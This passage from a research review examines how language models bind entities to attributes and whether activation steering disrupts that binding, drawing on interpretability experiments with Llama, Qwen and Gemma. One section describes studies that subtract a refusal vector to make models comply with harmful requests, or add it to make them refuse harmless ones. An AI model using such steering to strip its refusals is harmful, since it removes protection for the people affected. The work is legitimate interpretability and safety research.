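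Matrices fitted to one domain also predicted the indices in another imperfectly, with R² values mostly between 0.45 and 0.8 in the short version of the paper, from March 2026. Adding the average difference between the two domains to the activations improved the predictions. Dai and colleagues suggest that the directions for a passage's subject matter are not perpendicular to those for the indices, so changing the subject shifts the coordinates. A steering vector that carries a topic could shift them too, though they did not test one.

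### How one shift turns China into France

One of the passages describes a table and a brush. These are four of its cells:

| | Made in (relation 1) | Designed in (relation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Table (entity 1) | Australia | Italy |
| Brush (entity 2) | China | France |

The question does not name the relation. The model sees "table to Australia" as an example and has to complete "brush to". The table is made in Australia, so the right answer is China, where the brush is made. Dai and colleagues chose this form because the model could answer a direct question by matching phrases, without using the grid.

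On their account the model proceeds as follows.

1. From "Australia" in the question, it takes the relation index, 1.
2. From "brush", it takes the entity index, 2.
3. At the last token, it combines them into the cell (2, 1).
4. It retrieves the attribute in the passage that occupies this cell, China.

Dai and colleagues then changed the relation index at "Australia" in the question from 1 to 2. The vector has the same form as the one for order, with the average coordinates for relation 1 subtracted from the average for relation 2. With this shift, the model retrieves from cell (2, 2) and answers "France". It still gives a country that the passage links to the brush, but confuses the place of manufacture with the place of design.

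This isn't a swap error, because France does belong to the brush. Shifting the entity index instead should cause one. Moving "brush" from 2 to 3 should make the model name the country where the third product is made. The researchers tried both kinds of shift, and also edited the last token, where the two indices come together. In each case, the average score of the original answer fell and that of the predicted wrong answer rose. They don't report how often the model's answer changed, so the experiment establishes the direction of the effect better than its reliability.

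In a related experiment, the researchers mapped the borders between cells. They moved an attribute in the passage, such as "Berlin", to thousands of points across the plane of the first two coordinates and asked the question to which Berlin was the answer. Berlin's score was highest near the middle of its own cell and fell gradually with distance. In some domains, a few cells were missing from the map and several attributes had overlapping scores, which suggests that two dimensions are too few to separate all twelve. Dai and colleagues used five dimensions when they steered.

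### Disturbing the grid

The most relevant test for steering is less targeted. Instead of moving an attribute to a chosen cell, the researchers disturbed all the attributes along the grid's directions and measured accuracy. For comparison, they used directions from a random matrix R:

along the binding subspace: h* = h + α Wᵀ(Wh)

along a random subspace: h* = h + α Rᵀ(Wh)

Here Wh is the attribute's own position on the grid. Both formulas add the same few numbers, but along different directions. As α increased, accuracy fell substantially with the binding directions and barely changed with the random ones.

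The binding formula roughly stretches the grid outwards, so the cells keep their order but move from their original positions. The errors presumably arise because the question still points to the old positions. Pushing activations in this subspace clearly harms answers about the passage, but the test measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether the model began to attribute one product's facts to another (a swap error), confused relations, or fabricated answers.

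Dai and colleagues also do not say whether the random disturbance had the same length as the one in the subspace, which depends on how they scaled the random matrix. Even at equal length, random directions barely overlap with the directions a model uses to represent information. A stronger control would use directions that carry other information, such as tone or topic. If accuracy stayed high with those directions too, one could conclude that binding is sensitive to this subspace in particular.

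Qwen3-8B, from a different family, gave the same pattern of results. The indices were almost perfectly predictable, the signal peaked in the middle layers, and the attributes formed a grid. Disturbing the grid lowered accuracy, while random disturbances had little effect. Steering the indices also moved the scores in the predicted directions. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the passages are synthetic. On a set of real documents, the researchers could recover the indices reliably only when a document resembled those they had used to fit the matrix.

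A small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, carry the cell's coordinates to the last token. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with its average, and accuracy dropped sharply. It dropped much less when they did the same to randomly chosen heads.

### When a model develops a tag at all

Researchers study large models that are already trained, so their experiments can't explain why the models have such tags. Li and Webb looked for the cause in the training data of their small networks.

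Li and Webb's swap of average activations at the question token succeeded every time with varied data. The success rate, which they call the flip rate, fell when they restricted which words could fill which role or cut the vocabulary to five words. The five-word result needs some caution because they computed the averages on only half of the entities. Each average therefore covers very few entities, and a noisy vector could make the swap fail even if the network had a tag.

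They varied the training data more thoroughly on a companion task without entities. The network receives three words in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new words, and must continue the pattern. After "dog cat cat, pen cup" the answer is "cup". Swapping averages in a similar way should make it follow the other pattern. With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap flipped 5% of answers, compared with 95% for ten patterns. With at least 500 words, the rate was close to 100% even for two patterns.

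When half the words appeared only as A and half only as B, the networks still scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. With a small vocabulary, these networks failed when the roles were reversed. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if only one has an abstract tag that a vector can swap. The tag sometimes formed late. A 12-layer network with a 50-word vocabulary had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training.

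Large language models train on text far more varied than any of this, so they plausibly develop tags, as the experiments on Llama and Qwen indicate. Li and Webb note that they have not studied how this happens in large models.

Li and Webb also examined what the tag in the binding task contains. The sequences "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" contain the same pairs and have the same answer, "friendly", but Alice comes first in one and second in the other. Li and Webb copied the output of individual attention heads at the last token from the first sequence into the second. Two heads in the first layer shifted the scores towards "tall". Since only the order differs between the sequences, these heads must carry Alice's place in the sequence. Bob holds that place in the second sequence, so the copied output points to his attribute.

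Li and Webb's "binding ID" therefore records order here, much like the one in Llama. However, their task can't distinguish order from token position, because every sequence has five tokens, with the first entity always at the first token and the second always at the third. The experiment lacks the controls with filler words and interjections that separate order from position in Llama2-7B.

### Whether these are rival accounts

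For passages with one fact per entity, the binding ID and the order index mark the same pairs, and *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* treats them as interchangeable there. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise describes the order account as a sharper version of the binding ID account. The two lines of work mostly address different questions. Feng and Steinhardt's mixed tags show how the model compares tags, since any two work if they are far enough apart, even ones the model never produces. The order direction shows which tags the model produces.

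The grid extends storage by order to passages with several facts per entity. With only one kind of fact, it reduces to a line. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a possible mechanism, based on a complete analysis of a two-layer model trained on a retrieval task. The first layer writes an address for each fact, which is approximately the sum of an entity part and a relation part, and stores the content separately. The second layer finds the content by matching addresses. If large models do something similar, the additive binding vector is itself the sum of an entity index and a relation index.

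That reading is more likely but not established, because none of these papers measures how much the subspaces overlap within one model. The experiments also edit different tokens, at layer 8 of Llama2-7B in one case and between layers 10 and 20 of Llama3-8B-Instruct in another. Lexical retrieval, which relies on the words themselves, is an alternative to order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate subspaces for the two in the queries and keys of attention.

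The accounts predict different mistakes from a vector. If tags are arbitrary labels, a small disturbance should lower the model's confidence without favouring any particular wrong answer. If they lie along a line, the wrong answer should usually come from a neighbouring pair, as it did in the 20 near misses in Llama2-7B. If they lie on a grid, the wrong answer can also come from the right entity but the wrong relation. A test that gives each person only a country to live in cannot detect this error.

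## Long lists and contents that change

A model can use a record of order only if it can tell one position from the next. It mostly could with the seven boxes that Dai and colleagues used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to twenty items and found that positions in the middle are hard for models to tell apart, so models need other ways to find the right item there.

The passages in these studies describe a fixed situation, but in most texts the situation changes, as when someone moves house or empties a box. Research on changing contents suggests that models leave the original record unchanged and compute the changes only when asked a question.

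### Three routes to one answer

Suppose a passage says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The positional mechanism locates Tim in the fourth pair and retrieves that pair's item. The lexical mechanism carries the word "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to it. The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model obtained in an earlier step.

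The model needs the pointer to answer the question "Who loves tea?" Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain the word "tea", which comes later in the sentence, and the lexical mechanism has nothing to match. But the activations at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves this pointer, passes it to the last token and follows it to the name.

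Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched activations between two passages:

| Passage | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They ran the model on the second passage, saved the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the run on the original passage. The model then has to look something up in the original passage using directions made for the other one, and each mechanism leads to a different item:

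| Mechanism | What the copied activation points to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the item bound to Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer in the second passage, so the model might say it because the patch copied a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second passage with "cod", which does not occur in the original. If the patch copied a finished answer, the model would say "cod". The model did not say "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The usual patch therefore copies a pointer, which has nothing to refer to if the original passage has no cod. The model turns the pointer into an answer within the next layer.

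### The middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments, and two of the smaller models on all ten tasks. In most tasks a group has three members, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, and the main experiments use twenty groups.

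At the beginning and end of the list, the answer depended almost entirely on position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the other two mechanisms became more important. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the requested item was first in its group and the lexical one when it was last, while both contributed for the item between them. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which compares ways of encoding position, confirms this shift in balance.

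Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the position the patch pointed to and became rarer with distance. For instance, a model directed to the tenth group might name the item from the ninth or eleventh.

Longer lists also make longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the list of twenty. The padding made little difference, which means that the number of items matters more than the length of the text. Much heavier padding, up to 500 tokens between groups, weakened the lexical mechanism and made position even less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the first half of the list had almost no usable positional signal except at the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

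They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives a score to each group i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour a single group. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional mechanism also favours the groups near p. The curve's width σ depends on p and is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with position in the list.

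The researchers fitted the formula to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the music task, using 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. On combinations not used for fitting, the predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means identical. A version with position alone and no blur scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). A version with all three mechanisms but no blur scored 0.85.

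The 0.95 is the similarity of two probability distributions, averaged over many prompts, not the share of answers that the formula predicts. The distributions cover only items in the list, so this measure would not show whether a patch made the model more likely to name something from outside the passage.

Models also pick the wrong item from long texts without any intervention. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) finds that when models fail at synthetic binding tasks with a long gap before the question, they usually name another candidate rather than fail to answer. Restating the correct pair near the question raised the score of one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could evidently do the task but not reliably find the right pair from so far away.

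### The path through the question

Attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another in chosen layers, shows which tokens this information passes through. As described earlier, accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the last token could not attend to the entity in the question, such as "medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?"

Some of the information reached the last token through the word after "medicine". With the original block still in place, accuracy fell to 8% when Gur-Arieh and colleagues also stopped the last token from attending to that word, and to 6% when they instead stopped that word from attending to "medicine". Blocking only the last token's attention to the word after "medicine" lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

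When a question relies on the reflexive mechanism, the model has to copy the pointer to the entity in the question from that entity's earlier mention in the passage. Blocking this step in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. The lexical mechanism needs only the word itself, and accuracy on questions that can use it stayed at 90% even when the entity in the question could not attend to any entity in the passage, in any layer.

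*One mechanism for many mental spaces* also finds that models go back to the passage for each answer. Its passages give two entities two colours each. At the token of the entity in question, a probe could read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other entity's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. The difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. So the models don't seem to carry a separate record of each entity through the text.

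### How a model handles an object put into a box

The study of changing contents builds on earlier work on boxes that stay as they are. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B finds an object among seven boxes. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, and found a circuit, a set of components that do the task together. It consists of 72 attention heads in four groups:

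1. At the box's letter in the passage, structure readers collect information about the sentence.
2. At the same letter in the question, position detectors use this to work out where in the passage the object is.
3. At the last token, position transmitters bring in that place.
4. Also at the last token, value fetchers use the place to attend to the object and copy its name.

These 72 heads scored 66%, the same as the whole model, when the output of every other head was replaced by its average. Random sets of the same size scored zero. Two versions of the model with extra training on arithmetic scored 82% in full, and 72% and 73% with the same heads alone. The extra training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism, mainly the position transmitters and value fetchers.

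Nothing in those passages changes, so they cannot show whether a model updates its record. Tang and colleagues tested this in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B with probes at the last word of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama, probes for whether an object was in the named box were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time on objects mentioned in the text. The model therefore has no complete, up-to-date record of the boxes' contents at that point.

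Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model processes the changes to the box one at a time, with earlier states appearing in earlier layers. They found no sign of this. The model appears to collect everything relevant to the box in parallel once it has identified which box the question is about.

When the text adds an object to a box, the model uses much the same mechanism as for the initial contents. Path patching in CodeLlama found the same four groups of heads. The heads that read the passage are mostly different, but they do a similar job, and the directions that carry an object's place at the last token are practically the same. When Tang and colleagues patched only the directions they had identified for initial contents, the effect was just as strong for objects added later. An added vector that disturbs these directions would presumably affect both kinds of object.

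### Removing an object works differently

When the text removes an object, the model puts a tag on the object's name that makes it less likely to mention the object at all. As described earlier, erasing this signal at the name changes the answer, while erasing it at the box's number does not. The tag is not tied to a box, so the model in effect removes the object from every box at once. In the standard boxes task this does no harm, because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 passages for each of three cases in which it should cause errors, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

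| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from one box and then puts it into another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer repaired between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two cases, which supports the explanation. It repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's errors with the peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right. (Llama made too few errors of this kind for its repair rate of 50% to mean much.)

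These errors are omissions, in which the model leaves out an object that belongs in the box but doesn't add a wrong one. A test that counts only swaps and fabrications would miss them.

In CodeLlama, Tang and colleagues erased the corresponding tag at the name of an object newly put into a box. The model stopped naming that object, but it often stopped naming the box's original object too. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object one place away from the correct one in the passage. In about 10%, it listed objects from the beginning of the passage, and the remaining 10% had no clear pattern. It usually still named the right number of objects.

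Feng and Steinhardt's vectors changed each person's tag to the other's, so the wrong answer was built into the intervention. Here the researchers only deleted information, but most of the errors were still swap errors. The errors mainly involved neighbouring objects, as one would expect if the model stores binding as order. However, the deletion targeted the directions that a probe had linked to whether an object was in a box, and an ordinary steering vector might not affect those directions.

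The damage also depended on where in the text the object entered the box. In passages where no object moved between boxes, erasing the tag always removed the new object from the answer. The box's original contents were less likely to remain in the answer if the new object was added in the middle of the text.

CodeLlama tracks box contents poorly, which limits how far these results extend. In passages with up to twelve operations, it correctly named everything in a non-empty box less than 30% of the time, so the experiments on single operations use only passages where its first word was right. Llama-3.1-70B, shown two worked examples, scored 91% after one change to the box and 57% after seven. In Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, models of similar size tracked moving objects almost perfectly. However, those stories involve at most four objects, and the models had to say where an object was, while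 the boxes task requires them to name everything in a box.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg studied an update that changes two bindings at once. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next instruction is to swap the contents of R and S, and the question is what Box R now contains. A model could update its record as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original record and look up what was in Box S when asked about Box R.

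To test whether the model rewrites its record of the boxes' contents after a swap, the researchers patched activations either at the full stop after the swap sentence or at the colon just before the answer. If the model had already rewritten its record by the full stop, patching there should change the answers about all three boxes. That patch had a limited effect, mainly on the box the question was about, while patching at the colon strongly affected the answers about every box. The information about the sock also came directly from its first mention, not through the boxes' letters. The record of the original passage therefore stays in place, and the swap changes where the model retrieves information from.

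In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads picked the right one of the three objects 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of heads scored 34%, about chance. Circuits of 40 to 83 heads in three other Gemma and Llama models scored between 71% and 91%.

One group of heads in the circuit selects the position to read from. Oh and Demberg showed this by copying only the heads' attention weights, which determine the positions the heads read from but not the content at those positions. The researchers copied the weights from a passage in which the answer was the first object into the rabbit passage, where the correct answer is the second object. The score for "rabbit", the first object, rose by 6.79. In a control, they copied the weights from a passage with different objects but the answer in the same position. The score for the other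 passage's answer rose by only 0.26, so copying the weights does not transfer the object itself.

These are also the heads whose queries and keys they altered with the difference vectors described earlier. Those vectors changed the answers as well as the attention, but the effect depended on where the researchers added them:

| Vector added to, in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model | Attention switched to the other pair | Change in score towards the other object |
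|---|---|---|
| Query before the answer | 47% | 4.25 |
| Keys at the boxes' letters only | 42% | 0.04 |
| Keys at the objects only | 35% | 4.35 |
| Query, random vector of equal length | 6% | 0.48 |

Changing the keys at the boxes' letters redirected attention almost as often as changing the query did, but it barely changed the answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same contrast between letters and objects. Someone who measured only a steering vector's effect on attention could therefore report damage to binding that never appears in the answers.

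### Where an added vector could do damage

None of these experiments adds an ordinary steering vector, so what they imply for steering is inference.

In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the activations at the passage's entities hold the reflexive pointers in layers 6 to 12 and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. The information needed to retrieve the answer has reached the last token by layers 16 to 18, and the answer appears soon after. A vector added at every token in the middle layers would be present at all of these steps. One added only at the last token, after the model has retrieved the answer, can't redirect the lookup, though it could still make another word more likely. The layer numbers will differ in other models, but in every model Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, the patch copied the answer instead of the pointers after a certain layer. An experimenter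 can find that layer before choosing where to steer.

Switching the vector off should restore correct answers if it was added only after the model processed the passage, because the record is still intact. If the vector was present while the model processed the passage, the keys and values stored for those tokens keep its effects, so switching it off would not help unless the model processed the passage again.

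Questions about changed contents are probably more vulnerable than questions about initial contents, because they require extra steps. If a vector interfered only with the swap information, the model would answer "rabbit" for Box R, as if the swap had never happened. Under the definition used here, that answer is a swap error because the rabbit is now in Box S, but the original binding could be undamaged.

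Items in the middle of a long list should have the least margin for error. The formula shows why. Without a patch, all three mechanisms point to the correct group, and its lead over the next group is

lead = w_pos · [N(0) − N(1)] + w_lex + w_ref

where N(0) is the height of the bell curve at its centre and N(1) its height one place away. If the curve has a width of 1, the difference between the two heights is about 0.157. If it has a width of 4, the difference is about 0.003, some fifty times smaller. (These widths are only for illustration.) In the middle of the list, the correct item therefore owes its lead over its neighbours almost entirely to the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and a vector that weakened them would leave the model choosing among several items with similar scores.

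Having three mechanisms gives the model some protection. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them point to the same item, the model consistently chose that item. When they made the lexical or reflexive mechanism point to a word missing from the passage, the model relied on position instead, which works well enough at the ends of a list but is unreliable in the middle.

The three mechanisms protect less than three independent backups would, because they all send their information through the entity in the question to the last token. Knockout at that point reduced accuracy to between 6% and 8%. Prakash and colleagues likewise found limited redundancy among the heads of Llama-7B. Switching off the value fetchers reduced the whole model's accuracy from 66% to 19%, and switching off the position detectors reduced it to 4%, compared with 14% for guessing among seven boxes. The circuit on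 its own fell to zero accuracy without its value fetchers, so other heads in the whole model did compensate a little.

A steering vector could therefore weaken one mechanism without causing any errors on short passages. A passage about Alice and Bob, for example, has only a first and a last pair, and position alone is usually enough to identify either one. If the vector weakened the lexical mechanism, the model should first confuse neighbours in the middle of long lists, on questions that ask for the last item in a group.

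## Whether ordinary steering vectors reach the binding mechanism

No known study has counted the binding errors caused by steering vectors that have nothing to do with the entities or attributes in the prompt. For example, someone might make a concision vector from pairs of short and long answers, add it to a model's activations, and ask where Bob lives. In the closest experiment, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) measured accuracy on questions preceded by a misleading fact, but did not count how many of the wrong answers repeated that fact.

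The arguments below about how an ordinary steering vector could cause binding errors, which concern keys, queries and normalisation, are inferences from the architecture, not experimental results.

### What cancels when every token gets the same vector

Take one attention head that looks up Bob's country. Let x_i be the residual stream at the i-th candidate in the passage, and x_q the stream at the token where the lookup happens. The head computes a key k_i = W_K x_i and a query q = W_Q x_q, and the candidate's score is q·k_i. If we add the same vector a = αv at every token, the score becomes

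(q + W_Q a)·(k_i + W_K a) = q·k_i + q·W_K a + W_Q a·k_i + W_Q a·W_K a

The second and fourth terms are the same for every candidate. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so these two terms cancel. The vector has changed every key, but that change alone doesn't affect the attention weights.

Adding the same vector at every position also leaves the differences between binding IDs unchanged, because (x_i + a) − (x_j + a) = x_i − x_j. Such a vector therefore cannot swap two binding IDs the way Feng and Steinhardt's vectors did.

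The cancellation is exact only without rotary position embeddings. These rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the term q·W_K a varies with the candidate's distance from the question. The vector would then bias attention towards some positions in the text, much like the bias towards later countries in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment. The argument also applies only to the layer where the vector is added. Later layers compute new information from the altered residual stream, and their effects may differ between tokens.

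### A changed query

The term W_Q a·k_i, which comes from the change to the query, does not cancel. It raises or lowers each candidate's attention score by an amount that depends on that candidate's key. The term does not contain q, so it is the same for every question.

If the term is large, wrong answers should therefore concentrate on one or two items, while the model still answers questions about those items correctly. For example, a vector that happened to point along the order direction might push the model towards the last items in a list for every question. In Feng and Steinhardt's swap, by contrast, the model exchanged Alice's and Bob's countries in its answers.

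The vectors made by Dai and colleagues and by Li and Webb redirected a lookup from the question's side. An ordinary steering vector would have to share part of their direction to do the same. That could happen by accident if, say, the preferred option always came first in the prompts used to make the vector, because the vector would then contain order as well as the behaviour.

### When only some tokens get the vector

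If a vector a is added at candidate i's token but not at candidate j's, the difference between their residual streams becomes x_i − x_j + a. The term q·W_K a then raises or lowers only candidate i's attention score, so it no longer cancels when the two scores are compared.

Some methods steer only some tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add a vector at as few as four prompt tokens, two at the start and two at the end. If a prompt began with "Alice lives in France", the vector would alter the stream at "Alice" but not at "Bob". A vector added only after the prompt, as in Panickssery and colleagues' method, can also leave some mentions of the names steered and others unsteered. In a long answer, the model may mention Alice and Bob again, and it can then attend to both the unsteered names in the passage and the steered names in its own text.

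The damage should depend on how much of the steering vector lies in the binding subspace. Dai and colleagues steered within a five-dimensional subspace of Llama3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space. On average, a random vector has 5/4,096 of its squared length in a subspace of that size, or about 3.5% of its length. A steering vector for a topic may overlap with the binding subspace much more, because changing the subject matter shifts the coordinates there.

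### How normalisation shrinks the differences

Before each attention layer, the model normalises the residual stream, which roughly means dividing it by its length. An added vector that lengthens the stream can therefore shrink everything else in it, including the binding information, even if the vector has no component in the binding subspace.

Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and r times as long. By Pythagoras, adding it makes the stream √(1 + r²) times as long, so after normalisation the original content is 1/√(1 + r²) of its former size. When r = 1, this factor is about 0.71, and because it applies to both the query and the key, their product is halved.

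Now let the head choose among eight entities, with the right one scoring 4 points above each of the others. Its weight is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 7) = 0.89

After steering with r = 1 the gap is 2, and the weight is

e² / (e² + 7) = 0.51

If the vector enters only at the token where the lookup happens, the keys keep their size and the damage is smaller:

| Length of the vector relative to the stream | Gap, all tokens steered | Weight on the right entity, all tokens steered | Weight, only the last token steered |
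|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 3.67 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

A weight of 0.51 need not produce a wrong answer, since the right entity still gets more than seven times the weight of any other. But another entity now needs a bonus of only 2 points to draw level, down from 4 before steering. A changed query that would have been harmless on its own could now be enough to produce a wrong answer.

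The calculation is heavily simplified. It covers one head in one layer, gives all seven wrong entities the same score, and lets the head attend to nothing else. It assumes that the vector itself adds nothing to the scores. It also ignores the learned weights in the normalisation step and the later layers' additions to the stream, which may reduce the vector's share of it. Some recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, normalise queries and keys a second time, which would undo a change that only shrank them.

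Steering vectors in practice are often shorter than in the r = 1 example. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* gives each strength as a share of the stream's typical length, and limits it to the range in which the text stays fluent. Depending on the behaviour, the limits run from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.02 to 0.1 in Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Shrinkage at these strengths would be negligible in the Gemma models. In the Qwen model, a vector at the highest limit, 0.8, would reduce the weight in the example to 0.62 while the text still read well.

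At very large strengths, the steering vector overrides the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the steering strength α grows, the scores for the next token approach values that depend only on the steering vector. When they steered models at a strength of 200, the most probable tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics vector. A model in that state no longer uses its record of the passage, but its errors would be fabrications or incoherent text, which would reveal little about binding.

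The same paper also proves that steering always raises the average prediction error of an idealised model that has learned its training data perfectly. When α is small, the increase is proportional to α², so halving the strength cuts the harm to about a quarter. In real models tested on a million tokens of web text, the error also rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction. The score gap likewise shrinks in proportion to r² when r is small, because 1/(1 + r²) is then close to 1 − r². A weak vector might therefore do very little damage by shrinking the gap.

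### Refusal steering with the attention weights frozen

If steering vectors could work only by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, some harm to binding would be hard to avoid. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested whether refusal steering depends on such changes. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, they added a refusal vector at every token to make the models refuse harmless requests, or subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones.

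For each new token, the researchers ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. Then they ran it with steering but forced every head to use the saved weights. The steering vector could still change what the heads copied, but not how much they copied from each token. In other runs, the researchers froze the attention values instead, or removed only the steering vector's direct contribution to one part of the model.

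| Intervention during steering | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 8.83% |
| Values frozen | 64.00% |
| Direct contribution to the values removed | 47.00% |
| Direct contribution to the feed-forward layers removed | 45.17% |

Refusal steering therefore works mostly through the values and the feed-forward layers. Almost none of the connections most important for carrying its effect lead into queries or keys, which supports this conclusion. Attention made some difference, most clearly in the Llama model, where freezing it reduced the success rate on harmful requests from 85% to 70%.

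A steering vector that acts through an attention head's values is less likely to disrupt binding than one that redirects attention. Attention weights add up to one, so a vector present at every token adds nearly the same thing to a head's output whichever entity the head attends to. Cheng and colleagues calculated this contribution for individual heads and translated it into words. One head in Gemma produced "prohibition" and "forbidding", whatever the prompt. Such a contribution can make particular words more likely to appear in the answer, but it does not bind France to Bob.

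The experiment shows that refusal hardly depends on how steering changes attention, not that attention stays the same. A model can refuse based on the general character of a request, but it has to attend to one particular word to find Bob's country. The vector may well shift attention enough to disrupt this lookup without affecting refusal. The study covers only refusal and did not test whether the steered models could answer questions about the contents of a passage.

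Cheng and colleagues zeroed about 85% of a refusal vector's coordinates in Gemma and 96% in Llama, and the vector kept most of its effect. It may therefore be possible to remove any part of a vector that overlaps with the binding subspace and still change the behaviour, but they did not try this.

### Steering four tokens instead of all of them

The experiments by Bao and colleagues compare vectors added at every token, including those of the answer, with vectors added at only four prompt tokens. They trained the vectors to bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into the model's answers. They then measured accuracy on a short version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. These are the results for one of their two training methods:

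| Model | Unsteered | Every token steered | Four tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Word problems require binding because the model must remember which number belongs to which entity. The vectors added everywhere lowered scores by 68 to 90 points on the word problems, but by 12 to 33 points on tinyMMLU, a shortened general-knowledge exam that relies much less on binding.

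The difference may not be due to binding. A word problem also takes many steps of written reasoning, and a vector added at every step has many chances to disrupt the calculation or change the subject to a bridge. The study reports only accuracy, and determining whether the model mixed up the quantities would require examining its wrong answers.

Bao and colleagues explain that four-token steering acts mainly through the keys and values stored for the prompt and disturbs attention less. This agrees with the deduction that a vector can do more damage when it is present at every step of a lookup. In the Gemma models, however, the four-token vectors were also less effective on these long prompts, so they may do less harm partly because they steer less. The Qwen model provides better evidence, because its four-token vector scored higher than the full one on a combined measure of concept, relevance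 and fluency (1.04 against 0.75 out of 2) and still did far less harm to arithmetic.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Most steering studies check a few side effects that the researchers picked in advance. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures them systematically across 67 behaviours, including empathy, thoroughness and a tendency towards minimal answers, in the two Gemma models and the Qwen model mentioned above. In each model, about 50 of the behaviours had a steering vector that reliably changed the behaviour it targeted.

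The researchers applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, including vague requests, coding problems and angry customer messages. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a line through the scores, whose slope shows how much steering the first behaviour changes the second. They call the table of these slopes a cross-effect matrix.

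Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but a few in the smaller Gemma model were near or above one point. For instance, steering that model towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points.

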